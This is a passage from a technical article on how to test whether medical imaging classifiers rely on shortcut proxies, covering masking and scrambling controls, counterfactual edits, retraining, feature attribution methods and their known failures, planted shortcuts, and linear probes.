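The models do best when the disc is visible and hardly better than chance when it is hidden, which is roughly what one would hope for. The masks therefore revealed no shortcut.

A proxy can lie inside the correct region. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the size of the cup, a hollow in the optic disc, relative to the disc. Disc size alone isn't a sign of the disease. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the models that saw only the disc rose to 1.0. These models apparently took a larger disc as a sign of glaucoma, though they may have reacted to the thin ring of tissue that the enlargement uncovered around the disc. The result also doesn't show that models trained on whole photographs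 have the same fault. Masks that hide or show the whole disc couldn't have revealed the reliance on disc size, because they hide or show the size of the disc and the size of the cup together.

Tests on other hospitals' data were inconclusive. On full X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, the models trained on images without the lung rectangle got AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for those trained on full images. This fits the idea that proxies around the lungs don't carry over to other hospitals. However, the first group of models weren't trained on any full X-rays, and this alone could have lowered their scores.

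### Scrambling a tumour but keeping its size

*Radiomics* means computing numerical features, such as brightness, shape and texture, from a tumour that someone has outlined on a scan. Researchers use these features to predict outcomes such as how long a patient will live. The obvious proxy is the tumour's volume, since larger tumours tend to be more dangerous and a doctor can measure volume without machine learning. To test whether a model relies on more than volume, researchers can destroy the texture and keep the volume, since hiding the tumour would remove both.

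In *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019), Welch and colleagues tested a well-known set of four features by randomly rearranging the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of each scan, keeping the tumour's outline in place, and computing the features again. They scored the predictions with the *concordance index*, which is similar to the AUC and gives the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first.

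| Input | Head and neck cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Features from the real scans | 0.64 | |
| Features from the scrambled scans | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Tumour volume alone | 0.64 | |

The features performed just as well on noise. *Vulnerabilities of radiomics*, a German commentary on the study, reports that three of the four features correlated with tumour volume, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.99. "Grey level nonuniformity" and a variant of it had the highest correlations. These two are supposed to measure texture, but their formula adds up counts without correcting for tumour size, so larger tumours get higher values.

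Benjamin Haibe-Kains's laboratory in Toronto has turned this kind of test into software. Its program *readii* can shuffle the existing voxel values, replace them with random values from the same range, or resample them. It can do each of these in the tumour, in everything except the tumour, or in the whole image, which gives nine controls. The choice of region determines what the control can show:

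| Region shuffled | What the features can still use |
|---|---|
| Tumour | Volume, outline, the tumour's overall brightness, the surroundings |
| Everything except the tumour | The whole tumour |
| Whole image | Volume and outline |

If a prediction still works after the values inside the tumour are shuffled, it doesn't depend on texture, but it might still depend on brightness, because shuffling moves the values without changing them. If it also works after the whole image is shuffled, volume and outline are enough. The laboratory's READII-2-ROQC (2026) includes these controls in a complete analysis. In bhklab's *Usage Guide*, the user creates the scrambled images before extracting any features, so the controls are ready before the first results.

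Radiomics software gets the tumour outline as a separate file, so it can still measure the tumour's volume when the whole image is noise. A neural network that receives only the image would lose that information. But if the image was cropped tightly around the tumour first, the size of the crop may still reveal the volume.

Even when one set of features fails, scans may still contain information beyond volume. *A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2021) compared predictions from several teams. Those from hand-designed features had correlations of 0.79 and 0.85 with tumour volume. The best network that used only the images had a correlation of 0.22, and its AUC of 0.77 was better than that of volume alone. Scrambling that network's input would be a good next step, because a low correlation with volume doesn't rule out other proxies.

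Controls of this kind also work in training. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) suggests training one cancer model on only the empty background of tissue slides, and another on slides without the regions essential for the label. Both models should do badly. If either does well, it is using something other than the relevant tissue to predict the label.

### Generating the image that would have been

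Black rectangles and scrambled voxels are crude. Ideally, the tester would have two scans of the same patient that differ only in the proxy. A *counterfactual image* is a computer-generated approximation of the second scan, such as the same chest without a pacemaker. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng and colleagues add or remove a suspected shortcut with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. An automatically chosen mask limits the change to one part of the image.

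DeGrave and colleagues used a less targeted method, training a network to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, without specifying what to change. The network made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the image. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the new images to the opposite class, so the edited features together are enough to reverse the prediction. But because the network changed the real signs of disease and the proxies at the same time, the reversal can't be attributed to either alone.

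Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, measured how much a classifier relied on each proxy separately. The classifier detected Parkinson's disease in brain scans of 835 people, 426 of whom had the disease, from nine sites. To remove the influence of the site, they edited the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer rather than the scans. A generative model estimated what those activations would have been without that influence, and the rest of the classifier made its prediction from the edited activations.

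Removing the site lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, a loss of a little over a third of the classifier's 0.24 lead over chance. Removing sex changed the AUC by only 0.004. Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the classifier used the site, but not sex, as a shortcut. The remaining AUC of 0.65 suggests that it relied on more than the site.

These results depend on what the edit removes. If it removes too little of the proxy, the classifier will seem not to use it. If it also removes signs of disease, the classifier will seem to depend on the proxy more than it does. This second error is a real risk when some sites have more patients than others, because the generative model may then learn signs of Parkinson's as features of a site.

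In 2023, Miguel Monteiro and colleagues proposed three checks for generated counterfactuals, which also make sense for edited activations:

- Setting the site to the value it already has should change nothing.
- After the site is changed from A to B, a separately trained classifier should recognise the result as B.
- Changing the site from A to B and back again should restore the original.

A tester should add a fourth check: train classifiers for age, sex and disease severity, and confirm that their predictions stay the same after the edit. For images, subtracting the original from the edited image also helps. If removing a pacemaker has changed the outline of the heart, the edit has failed, even if the result looks realistic.

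Even with a perfect edit, a stable AUC is weak evidence that the model ignores the proxy. If patients and healthy people are equally likely to be women, a model could add a small bonus to every woman's score, and the edit would barely change its AUC. Measuring how much people's scores change on average would reveal the bonus.

### Unnatural inputs

A model trained without any images containing black rectangles may do badly on an image with one, whatever the rectangle covers. Air looks black on an X-ray, so a black rectangle over the lung might even resemble a collapsed lung.

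This makes it hard to interpret a drop after cropping. In *Virtual-Eyes*, Hoq (2026) tested software that restricts lung scans to the lungs before a model predicts cancer. The software raised the per-patient AUC of RAD-DINO, a general-purpose network for X-ray images, from 0.646 to 0.683, or from 0.619 to 0.735 with a different way of combining the slices. Two other models, Sybil and ResNet-18, got worse, which Hoq takes as a sign that they relied on shortcuts or on context outside the lungs. That may be right, but Sybil's developers trained it on complete scans, so unfamiliar input could explain at least some of its drop. A control like DeGrave's random patches would help by measuring how much the score drops after removing equally large areas that contain nothing relevant.

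Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2019, *ROAR* ("remove and retrain"), to test methods that rank pixels by importance. The tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how far the accuracy drops. Because the new model was trained on altered images, the drop should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliarity.

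Retraining can greatly change how much accuracy a model loses when part of its input is removed. Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network trained on intact images fell almost to zero accuracy on the altered ones, but a network retrained on altered images still got about 64% right, compared with about 77% on intact images. Without retraining, the removed pixels would have seemed indispensable. They also found that, for several popular methods of ranking pixels by importance, removing the top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones.

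But as with balanced training data, the result applies to a new model and doesn't show what the original used. For example, retraining the label detector from the table at the start on images without labels would produce a model that finds the lesion and gets 100%, although the original never used the lesion.

Retraining without a proxy can also fail to show that the original model relied heavily on it, because the new model can learn a redundant cue and reach the same accuracy. If the removed pixels differ from image to image, the pattern of holes may reveal the class, as the outline of the hidden lungs can.

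It makes sense to test both the original model and a retrained one. If only the original model's performance drops, either it relied on the proxy or the unnatural images made it do worse. The random-patch control can help distinguish these explanations. If both models' performance drops, the removed region held information that the rest of the image can't replace.

### Texture or shape

The longest argument over such tests concerns ordinary photographs. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, then the standard type for images.) They made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a common CNN, chose it 22% of the time. After training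 on images with randomly swapped textures, the same type of network chose the shape 81% of the time.

This does not establish that such networks recognise objects mainly by their texture, although many people took it to mean that. The percentages leave out every picture for which the answer matched neither cue. If a network named the shape in 90 of 1,000 pictures, the texture in 310 and something else in 600, its shape score would be 90 / 400, or 22.5%, although most of its answers matched neither cue. The test also shows only which cue the network favours when the two disagree. A network might choose the texture every time even if it could recognise nearly every object from either cue alone.

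In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues answered with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed one cue at a time, instead of making the cues compete, and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost. For example, shuffling a picture's patches destroys an object's overall shape but leaves its texture, and smoothing can remove fine texture while keeping the main edges. They found that the CNNs relied mostly on *local* shape, meaning small contours such as the outline of an ear, and that newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance substantially.

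The two results are more compatible than the titles suggest, since one measures which cue a network follows when cues conflict and the other measures how much worse it performs when a cue is suppressed. Suppression also has weaknesses. Networks can fall back on redundant cues, and the ranking of cues depends on how strongly the researchers suppress each one, because a filter that removes texture may also blur an ear. Testing people on the same pictures helps with the second problem by showing how much of the object is still recognisable.

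Burgert and colleagues also found that models for satellite images relied more on texture, while models for medical images relied most on colour. The colour of a tissue slide depends partly on the stain, which differs between laboratories. A pathology model that loses accuracy in greyscale may therefore have been using colour either as a sign of disease or as a clue to which hospital the slide came from.

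## What feature attributions show, and where they have misled

To edit a proxy out of an image, the tester has to know where it is. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on COVID-19 X-rays because saliency maps had highlighted those letters. A saliency map is a kind of *feature attribution*, a set of scores meant to measure how much each pixel or other input feature contributed to a prediction. Computing attributions doesn't require a list of suspected proxies, retraining or a second dataset. But people easily overinterpret them, because a map that highlights the lungs looks like proof that the model has found the disease.

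### What the methods compute

Let f(x) be the model's score for an input x with features x_1 to x_d. The simplest attribution is the *gradient*, ∂f/∂x_j, which measures how fast the score changes when feature j changes slightly. If the score is already near its limit, small changes may hardly move it, so even the feature that pushed it there can have a gradient near zero.

*Integrated gradients* reduces this problem by starting from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and averaging the gradient on the way to the real one:

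IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_j dt

In practice, software blends the baseline image into the input image in about 20 steps and takes the gradient at each. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, so a different baseline gives a different map. A pixel with the same value in both images always scores zero. With a black baseline, the dark air around a collapsed lung therefore scores close to zero, even if the model relies on it.

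*SHAP* uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features:

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S keep their real values and the others take values from baseline data. The result is the average change in this score from adding feature j when the features are added in random order.

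*LIME* makes many altered copies of the input, for example by hiding random patches, and records the model's score for each. It then fits a linear model to these scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the coefficients as the attribution. *Grad-CAM* uses a convolutional network's last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse map of where some pattern occurs. It multiplies each channel by the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel, adds the results and keeps the positive part. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the map often has only 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels.

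SHAP values are easy to work out for the four models, which detect a lesion, a "portable" label, at least one of the two, or both together. In this example, the X-ray being explained comes from a diseased patient and has both features, and the baseline is a healthy X-ray with neither.

| The model answers "diseased" if it detects | SHAP score of the label | SHAP score of the lesion |
|---|---|---|
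| the label | 1 | 0 |
| the lesion | 0 | 1 |
| either one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the "either one" model, the label adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second. In the "both together" model, it adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so the average is 1/2 in both models. But hiding the label changes nothing in the "either one" model and reverses the diagnosis in the "both together" model. SHAP correctly gives the label a role in both, but a tester can't work out from the scores what would happen without it.

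### A feature that helps without predicting anything

Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a feature can get a large weight although it has no relation to the target. Let z be the target, 1 for diseased and −1 for healthy. The model gets two features:

x1 = z + d

x2 = d

For example, x1 could be the brightness of a spot in the lung, x2 the brightness of an empty corner of the image, and d variation in exposure unrelated to the disease. If d follows a standard normal distribution, a model using only x1 is right for 84% of patients, and one using only x2 does no better than chance. But x1 − x2 equals z, so the best linear model uses both features and is always right. A feature like x2, which is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise, is called a *suppressor variable*.

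With a baseline of zero for both features, integrated gradients and SHAP agree on the attributions, which are x1 and −x2. Here they are for two diseased patients:

| | x1 | x2 | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed, d = 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Underexposed, d = −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 3 |

For the underexposed patient, all the evidence of disease seems to come from the empty corner, and the spot in the lung seems to count against disease.

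Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyzed many popular methods on a more general version of this example. The two features contain noise with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, and the best weight for x2 is −c × s1/s2 times the weight for x1. If c is 0.8 and x1 is three times as noisy as x2, then x2, which predicts nothing on its own, gets 2.4 times the weight of x1, so looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't help. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give x2 a nonzero score. (The published formula for integrated gradients contains squared features, which looks like a slip, because the score for a linear model is the weight times the feature's distance from the baseline. The conclusion is the same.) *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*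 (2021) found the same problem with LIME, SHAP and several other methods in simulations, but cautions that it's hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in practice.

Whether the attribution is wrong depends on what one wants to know. Under the definition Wilming and colleagues use, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and x2 is not. But the model does depend on x2, since changing the brightness of the corner changes the output. The attribution is therefore accurate as evidence for the third of the four claims, that the output depends causally on something besides the proxy.

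A highlighted corner has two possible explanations. The corner may predict the disease, in which case the model is probably using a shortcut. Or the corner may be a suppressor, which the model uses only to correct for exposure. That is harmless as long as the corner and the lung get the same exposure. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods that credit suppressors can't answer questions about confounding. A proxy-only baseline can help, because a model trained on the corner alone would do no better than chance if the corner were only a suppressor.

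Some methods do give x2 a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues proposed using the covariance of each feature with the model's output, which in the example is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. But this method can give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use. In the hospital with two scanners, a perfect lesion detector that ignores the scanner would still produce higher outputs for the portable machine, because its patients are sicker, so the covariance would give the scanner a nonzero score.

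### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A *complete* method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output f(x) and its average output on the baseline. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a *linear* method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone.

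Suppose a tester wants to know whether the output reacts when feature j moves a little way from its current value. The tester looks at the attribution and applies some rule, such as "the model is sensitive if the score is above 0.1". The theorem states that for any such rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the lowest probability of flagging a model, across all models that react to the feature, and specificity is the lowest probability of clearing one, across all models that don't. A rule guaranteed to catch 90% of sensitive models can be guaranteed to clear at most 10% of insensitive ones. Flagging 90% of models at random, without looking at the attribution, would do as well.

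Three models with a single feature show why. The baseline is 0 and the patient's value is 10.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 10 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Output rises |
| The smaller of x and 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | None |
| The smaller of x and 15 − x | 0 | 5 | 5 | Output falls |

Completeness alone requires the attribution to be 5 in each case. The attribution depends on how the model's output changes between the baseline and the patient, but the question is how the output changes near the patient.

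The theorem has two conditions. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the tester is asking about, and the family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and differently elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and for linear models attributions reveal the model's sensitivity exactly. The gradient works for very small changes, and the theorem doesn't cover it because it isn't a complete method.

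The guarantee is also about the worst case, and attributions might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions could predict which features made the output vary most. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the three image datasets. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, though, so their results may not apply to something like a hospital's tag on an X-ray, which covers hundreds of pixels.

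A tester who suspects that a model relies on a tag usually wants to know what would happen if the tag were removed completely. The tester could use the same X-ray without the tag as the baseline. The theorem then no longer applies, because the baseline lies within the range of changes in question, and the attributions to the tag's pixels add up to exactly the effect of removing it. But that effect is f(x) − f(x′), which the tester can get by running the model on both images.

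Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to query the model repeatedly with changed inputs. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, and the tester is looking for a change of at least ε in the output when the feature moves by up to δ, then n random queries raise no false alarms and have a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give 92%. For ten features that can all change at once, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 queries, so it helps to treat a whole tag as one feature.

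*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on ranking correlated features. Its authors checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can differ in which one they rely on. Unless the ranking changes from model to model, it has to be wrong about some of them or leave the two features tied. For boosted decision trees, an idealised formula puts the ratio between the two features' attributions at 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one feature would get about 5.3 times as much credit as the other. A proxy and a real sign of disease are often correlated, so a reassuring ranking for one model may not hold after the hospital retrains it.

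### Maps of untrained networks

A saliency map can look convincing even if the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Such networks do no better than chance on new images. If a method gives much the same map for a properly trained network as for one with random weights or shuffled training labels, the map can't be evidence of what the properly trained network learned.

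When the researchers randomised layers of the network, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Maps from *guided backpropagation*, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, hardly changed for any choice of layers. They looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without any training.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomized the weights in the top layers, the signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones. But when they plotted only the size of the scores, the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. This is partly because the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by x_j − x′_j, so with a black baseline, the scores still reflect the image's own pixel values.

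The outcome of the test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version, because their maps highlighted the right object for trained networks but not for random ones. When a photograph shows only a bird, even a good map should highlight the bird, so it may resemble the map of a random network that responds to outlines. Passing isn't strong evidence either, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent what the model uses.

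### Maps of chest X-rays

Many medical studies present saliency maps as a way to locate disease in an image. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on 10,675 X-rays from a pneumothorax dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset. They trained networks to classify the images, then measured how well each map matched the diseased area that experts had marked. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a map ranks every pixel inside the marked area above every pixel outside it.

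| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all marked areas in the training and validation data | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row is a kind of proxy-only baseline for maps, because it uses the same average area for every patient, whatever their X-ray shows. Only XRAI did significantly better than this baseline. On pneumothorax, four of the other methods did significantly worse than it and three did about as well.

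XRAI builds its map by adding whole regions of the image, starting with those that have the highest attributions. It was the best method at finding the disease, but it failed the weight-randomisation test on both datasets. Even after the researchers randomised the whole network, XRAI's map was more similar to the original than the maps of two different patients typically are, probably because its regions come from the image, not the network. Guided backpropagation passed here but not in the 2018 tests, which used different images and criteria.

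Arun and colleagues also trained two networks of the same design on the same data and compared their maps using a structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the similarity was 0.176 on pneumothorax and 0.270 on pneumonia. For XRAI, it was 0.643 and 0.836. So with most methods, a map may reflect chance variation in a single training run.

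Another team compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten findings in CheXpert, a large public set of chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same findings to set a human standard. The best combination was Grad-CAM with an ensemble of 30 DenseNet121 networks. Averaged over the findings, its overlap with the reference outlines was 24% lower than the radiologists' (95% interval 18% to 30%). For lung lesions, it was 76% lower. The maps did worst on small or oddly shaped findings, as expected from such a coarse grid, but on two of the ten findings they overlapped the reference more than the radiologists' outlines did.

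One of the ten findings was support devices, such as drains and pacemakers, which can serve as shortcuts for other diagnoses. The networks detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Since the maps often missed devices even when the device was the target, a map that doesn't highlight a drain is weak evidence that a pneumothorax model ignores it.

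A newer evaluation is no more encouraging. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Of these, 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. (The paper promotes a rival method.)

A map may also match the marked area poorly because the model relies on other cues. Arun and colleagues point out that most of a chest tube may lie outside the area marked as pneumothorax, and that the look of a portable X-ray isn't confined to any area. An accurate map of a model that uses such cues would get a bad score. Benchmarks that score maps partly by how well they agree with human reasoning, such as *Saliency-Bench*, have the same problem.

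### The right place and the wrong property

Even a map that matches the marked area perfectly shows only where the model found its evidence, not whether it used texture, brightness or shape, which can all occupy the same pixels. A model could recognise the portable scanner from the noise in the lungs, and its map would highlight the lungs. In the glaucoma study, models that saw only the optic disc seemed to use its size, which a map of the disc couldn't have revealed.

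*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared saliency maps from glaucoma networks with medical criteria, sector by sector within the optic disc. On the researchers' own images of glaucoma, most maps emphasised the upper and lower sectors, as doctors do. On images from other sources, the agreement disappeared, even where accuracy fell only slightly. Someone who had checked only the first dataset would have concluded that the networks had learned the medical criteria.

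Maps also tend to hide cues that are spread over the whole image, such as contrast or exposure. Suppose a model's score is the average brightness of all 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image plus the average brightness of the 400 pixels that make up a lesion. If every pixel gets brighter by the same amount, each average contributes half of the rise in the score. But the gradient is about 0.0025 for a pixel in the lesion and 0.00002 for one outside it, a difference of about 126 times. On a colour scale that runs from zero to the highest value, the map would show a bright lesion on an empty background, although the score depends equally on the average brightness of the whole image.

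For such a model, it would help to add up the attribution scores instead of looking at the map. Pixels outside the lesion account for half of the total gradient, which isn't apparent from the map. A more direct test is to change the exposure of the whole image and measure how the model's output score changes.

### Planted shortcuts

Attribution maps of ordinary models are hard to judge because nobody knows which features those models use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore trained models on images to which they had added a shortcut. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each training set, they marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

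To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the mark to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the mark if it moved more than 85% of these images to the marked class. Normal models had to move fewer than 10% for each of the three marks. They used the results of this test as the ground truth for judging the attributions.

They then showed images with the tag to both kinds of model and compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The scores use the same similarity index as Arun's team. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 is high.

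| Method | Hands, model relies on the tag | Hands, model ignores it | Dogs, model relies on the tag | Dogs, model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the model ignored it. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more when the model ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until someone edits the image to check. With the blurred background, every method performed poorly, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

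A practitioner who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On clean X-rays of hands, the two kinds of model produced maps with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no usable warning. That holds for guided backpropagation. The other maps did differ, but this wouldn't have alerted anyone, because Arun and colleagues found differences as large between two networks trained in the same way, and a practitioner usually has no normal model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be able to reveal an unknown shortcut.

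The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants saw the predictions of a dog-breed model and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some got SmoothGrad maps. Others got the training images that had influenced a prediction most, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept the user has defined, such as "tag". A control group got no explanation. The researchers warned one half of the design about possible shortcuts and not the other. These are the median ratings:

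| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. SmoothGrad may have helped a little, since people who used it rated the shortcut model one point below the normal one, with or without a warning. But they still gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital might well use a model with that rating.

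### The horse tag and the husky

Attributions have exposed real shortcuts. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. Their attribution maps highlighted a corner of some pictures, where a photographer's tag appeared. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had this tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the model classified the picture as a horse.

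The maps suggested where to look, and the two edits showed that the tag mattered. The tag was also fairly common, which made it easier to find. Someone who looks at the maps of ten random horse pictures has an 89% chance of seeing at least one with the tag, but the chance would be 10% if only 1% of the pictures had it. To make rare cues easier to find, Lapuschkin and colleagues had a computer group the maps of a whole dataset by similarity, so that a person could inspect a few typical maps from each group. Grouping could reveal a rare tag, but not a cue such as exposure that the maps don't show.

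Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, tested in 2016 whether explanations change people's minds. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

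This looks like the opposite of what the dog-breed study found, but the tasks were different. Snow is large and easy to name, and both errors pointed to it, so nearly half of the students had suspected it before they saw any explanation. The students also didn't see LIME's explanations of a *good* classifier. They might have lost trust in a sound model too, because, as the planted tags show, maps can highlight a conspicuous object that the model ignores.

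The sensible use of attributions is to extend a tester's list of suspected proxies. Adebayo's team advise computing them on images that contain the suspected mark, for the class associated with that mark. In practice, the tester looks at many images from every class, including the model's mistakes, and notes anything highlighted that a doctor wouldn't use. The tester then removes or swaps it, with random patches as a control, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on X-rays. If the edit has no effect, the highlight may have been a false alarm, or the model may have a redundant cue. To check for a redundant cue, the tester should repeat the edit on images without the lesion.

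## Whether the model uses a proxy that its internal representations contain

Attribution maps can't separate cues that share the same pixels, so a tester can also examine what the network has computed from those pixels. To train a probe for the patient's age, the tester runs the trained network on images labelled with age, records the vector each image produces at one layer, and fits a small model, usually a linear one, that predicts age from those vectors. The network's weights stay frozen. The tester then scores the probe on new patients.

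In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe to predict age from the second-to-last layer of a network that detects effusions in chest X-rays. The probe's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age. The probe therefore achieved about a quarter of the age-only network's improvement over guessing the average. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks trained on eye and skin images also encode patients' age, race and sex.

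But a network can encode a proxy without using it. Suppose the second-to-last layer contains only two numbers. L is 1 if there is a lesion and 0 if not, and S is 1 for the portable scanner and 0 for the fixed one:

h1 = L + S

h2 = L − S

Suppose h1 = L + S and h2 = L − S, where S identifies the scanner. If the network's disease score is h1 + h2, it equals 2L and doesn't depend on the scanner, but a probe that computes h1 − h2 gets 2S and identifies the scanner every time. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) describe this kind of case in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They compare probing to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity but unknown specificity.

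A probe can predict the proxy even from a layer that does not encode it. In the hospital example, suppose a layer encodes only whether each patient has the disease, and does so perfectly. A probe that guesses "portable" for diseased patients and "fixed" for everyone else would identify the scanner correctly for 88% of patients, compared with 70% for always guessing "fixed". Training and testing the probe on a matched set of patients would remove this advantage.

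A failed probe can be more informative. The disease score, before conversion to a probability, is usually a weighted sum of the activations in the second-to-last layer. If that score tracked the scanner, a linear probe with the same weights would too, so a linear probe's failure at that layer is evidence that the score doesn't track the scanner. At earlier layers, a linear probe may miss information that later, nonlinear layers can still extract.

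### What the probe learned by itself

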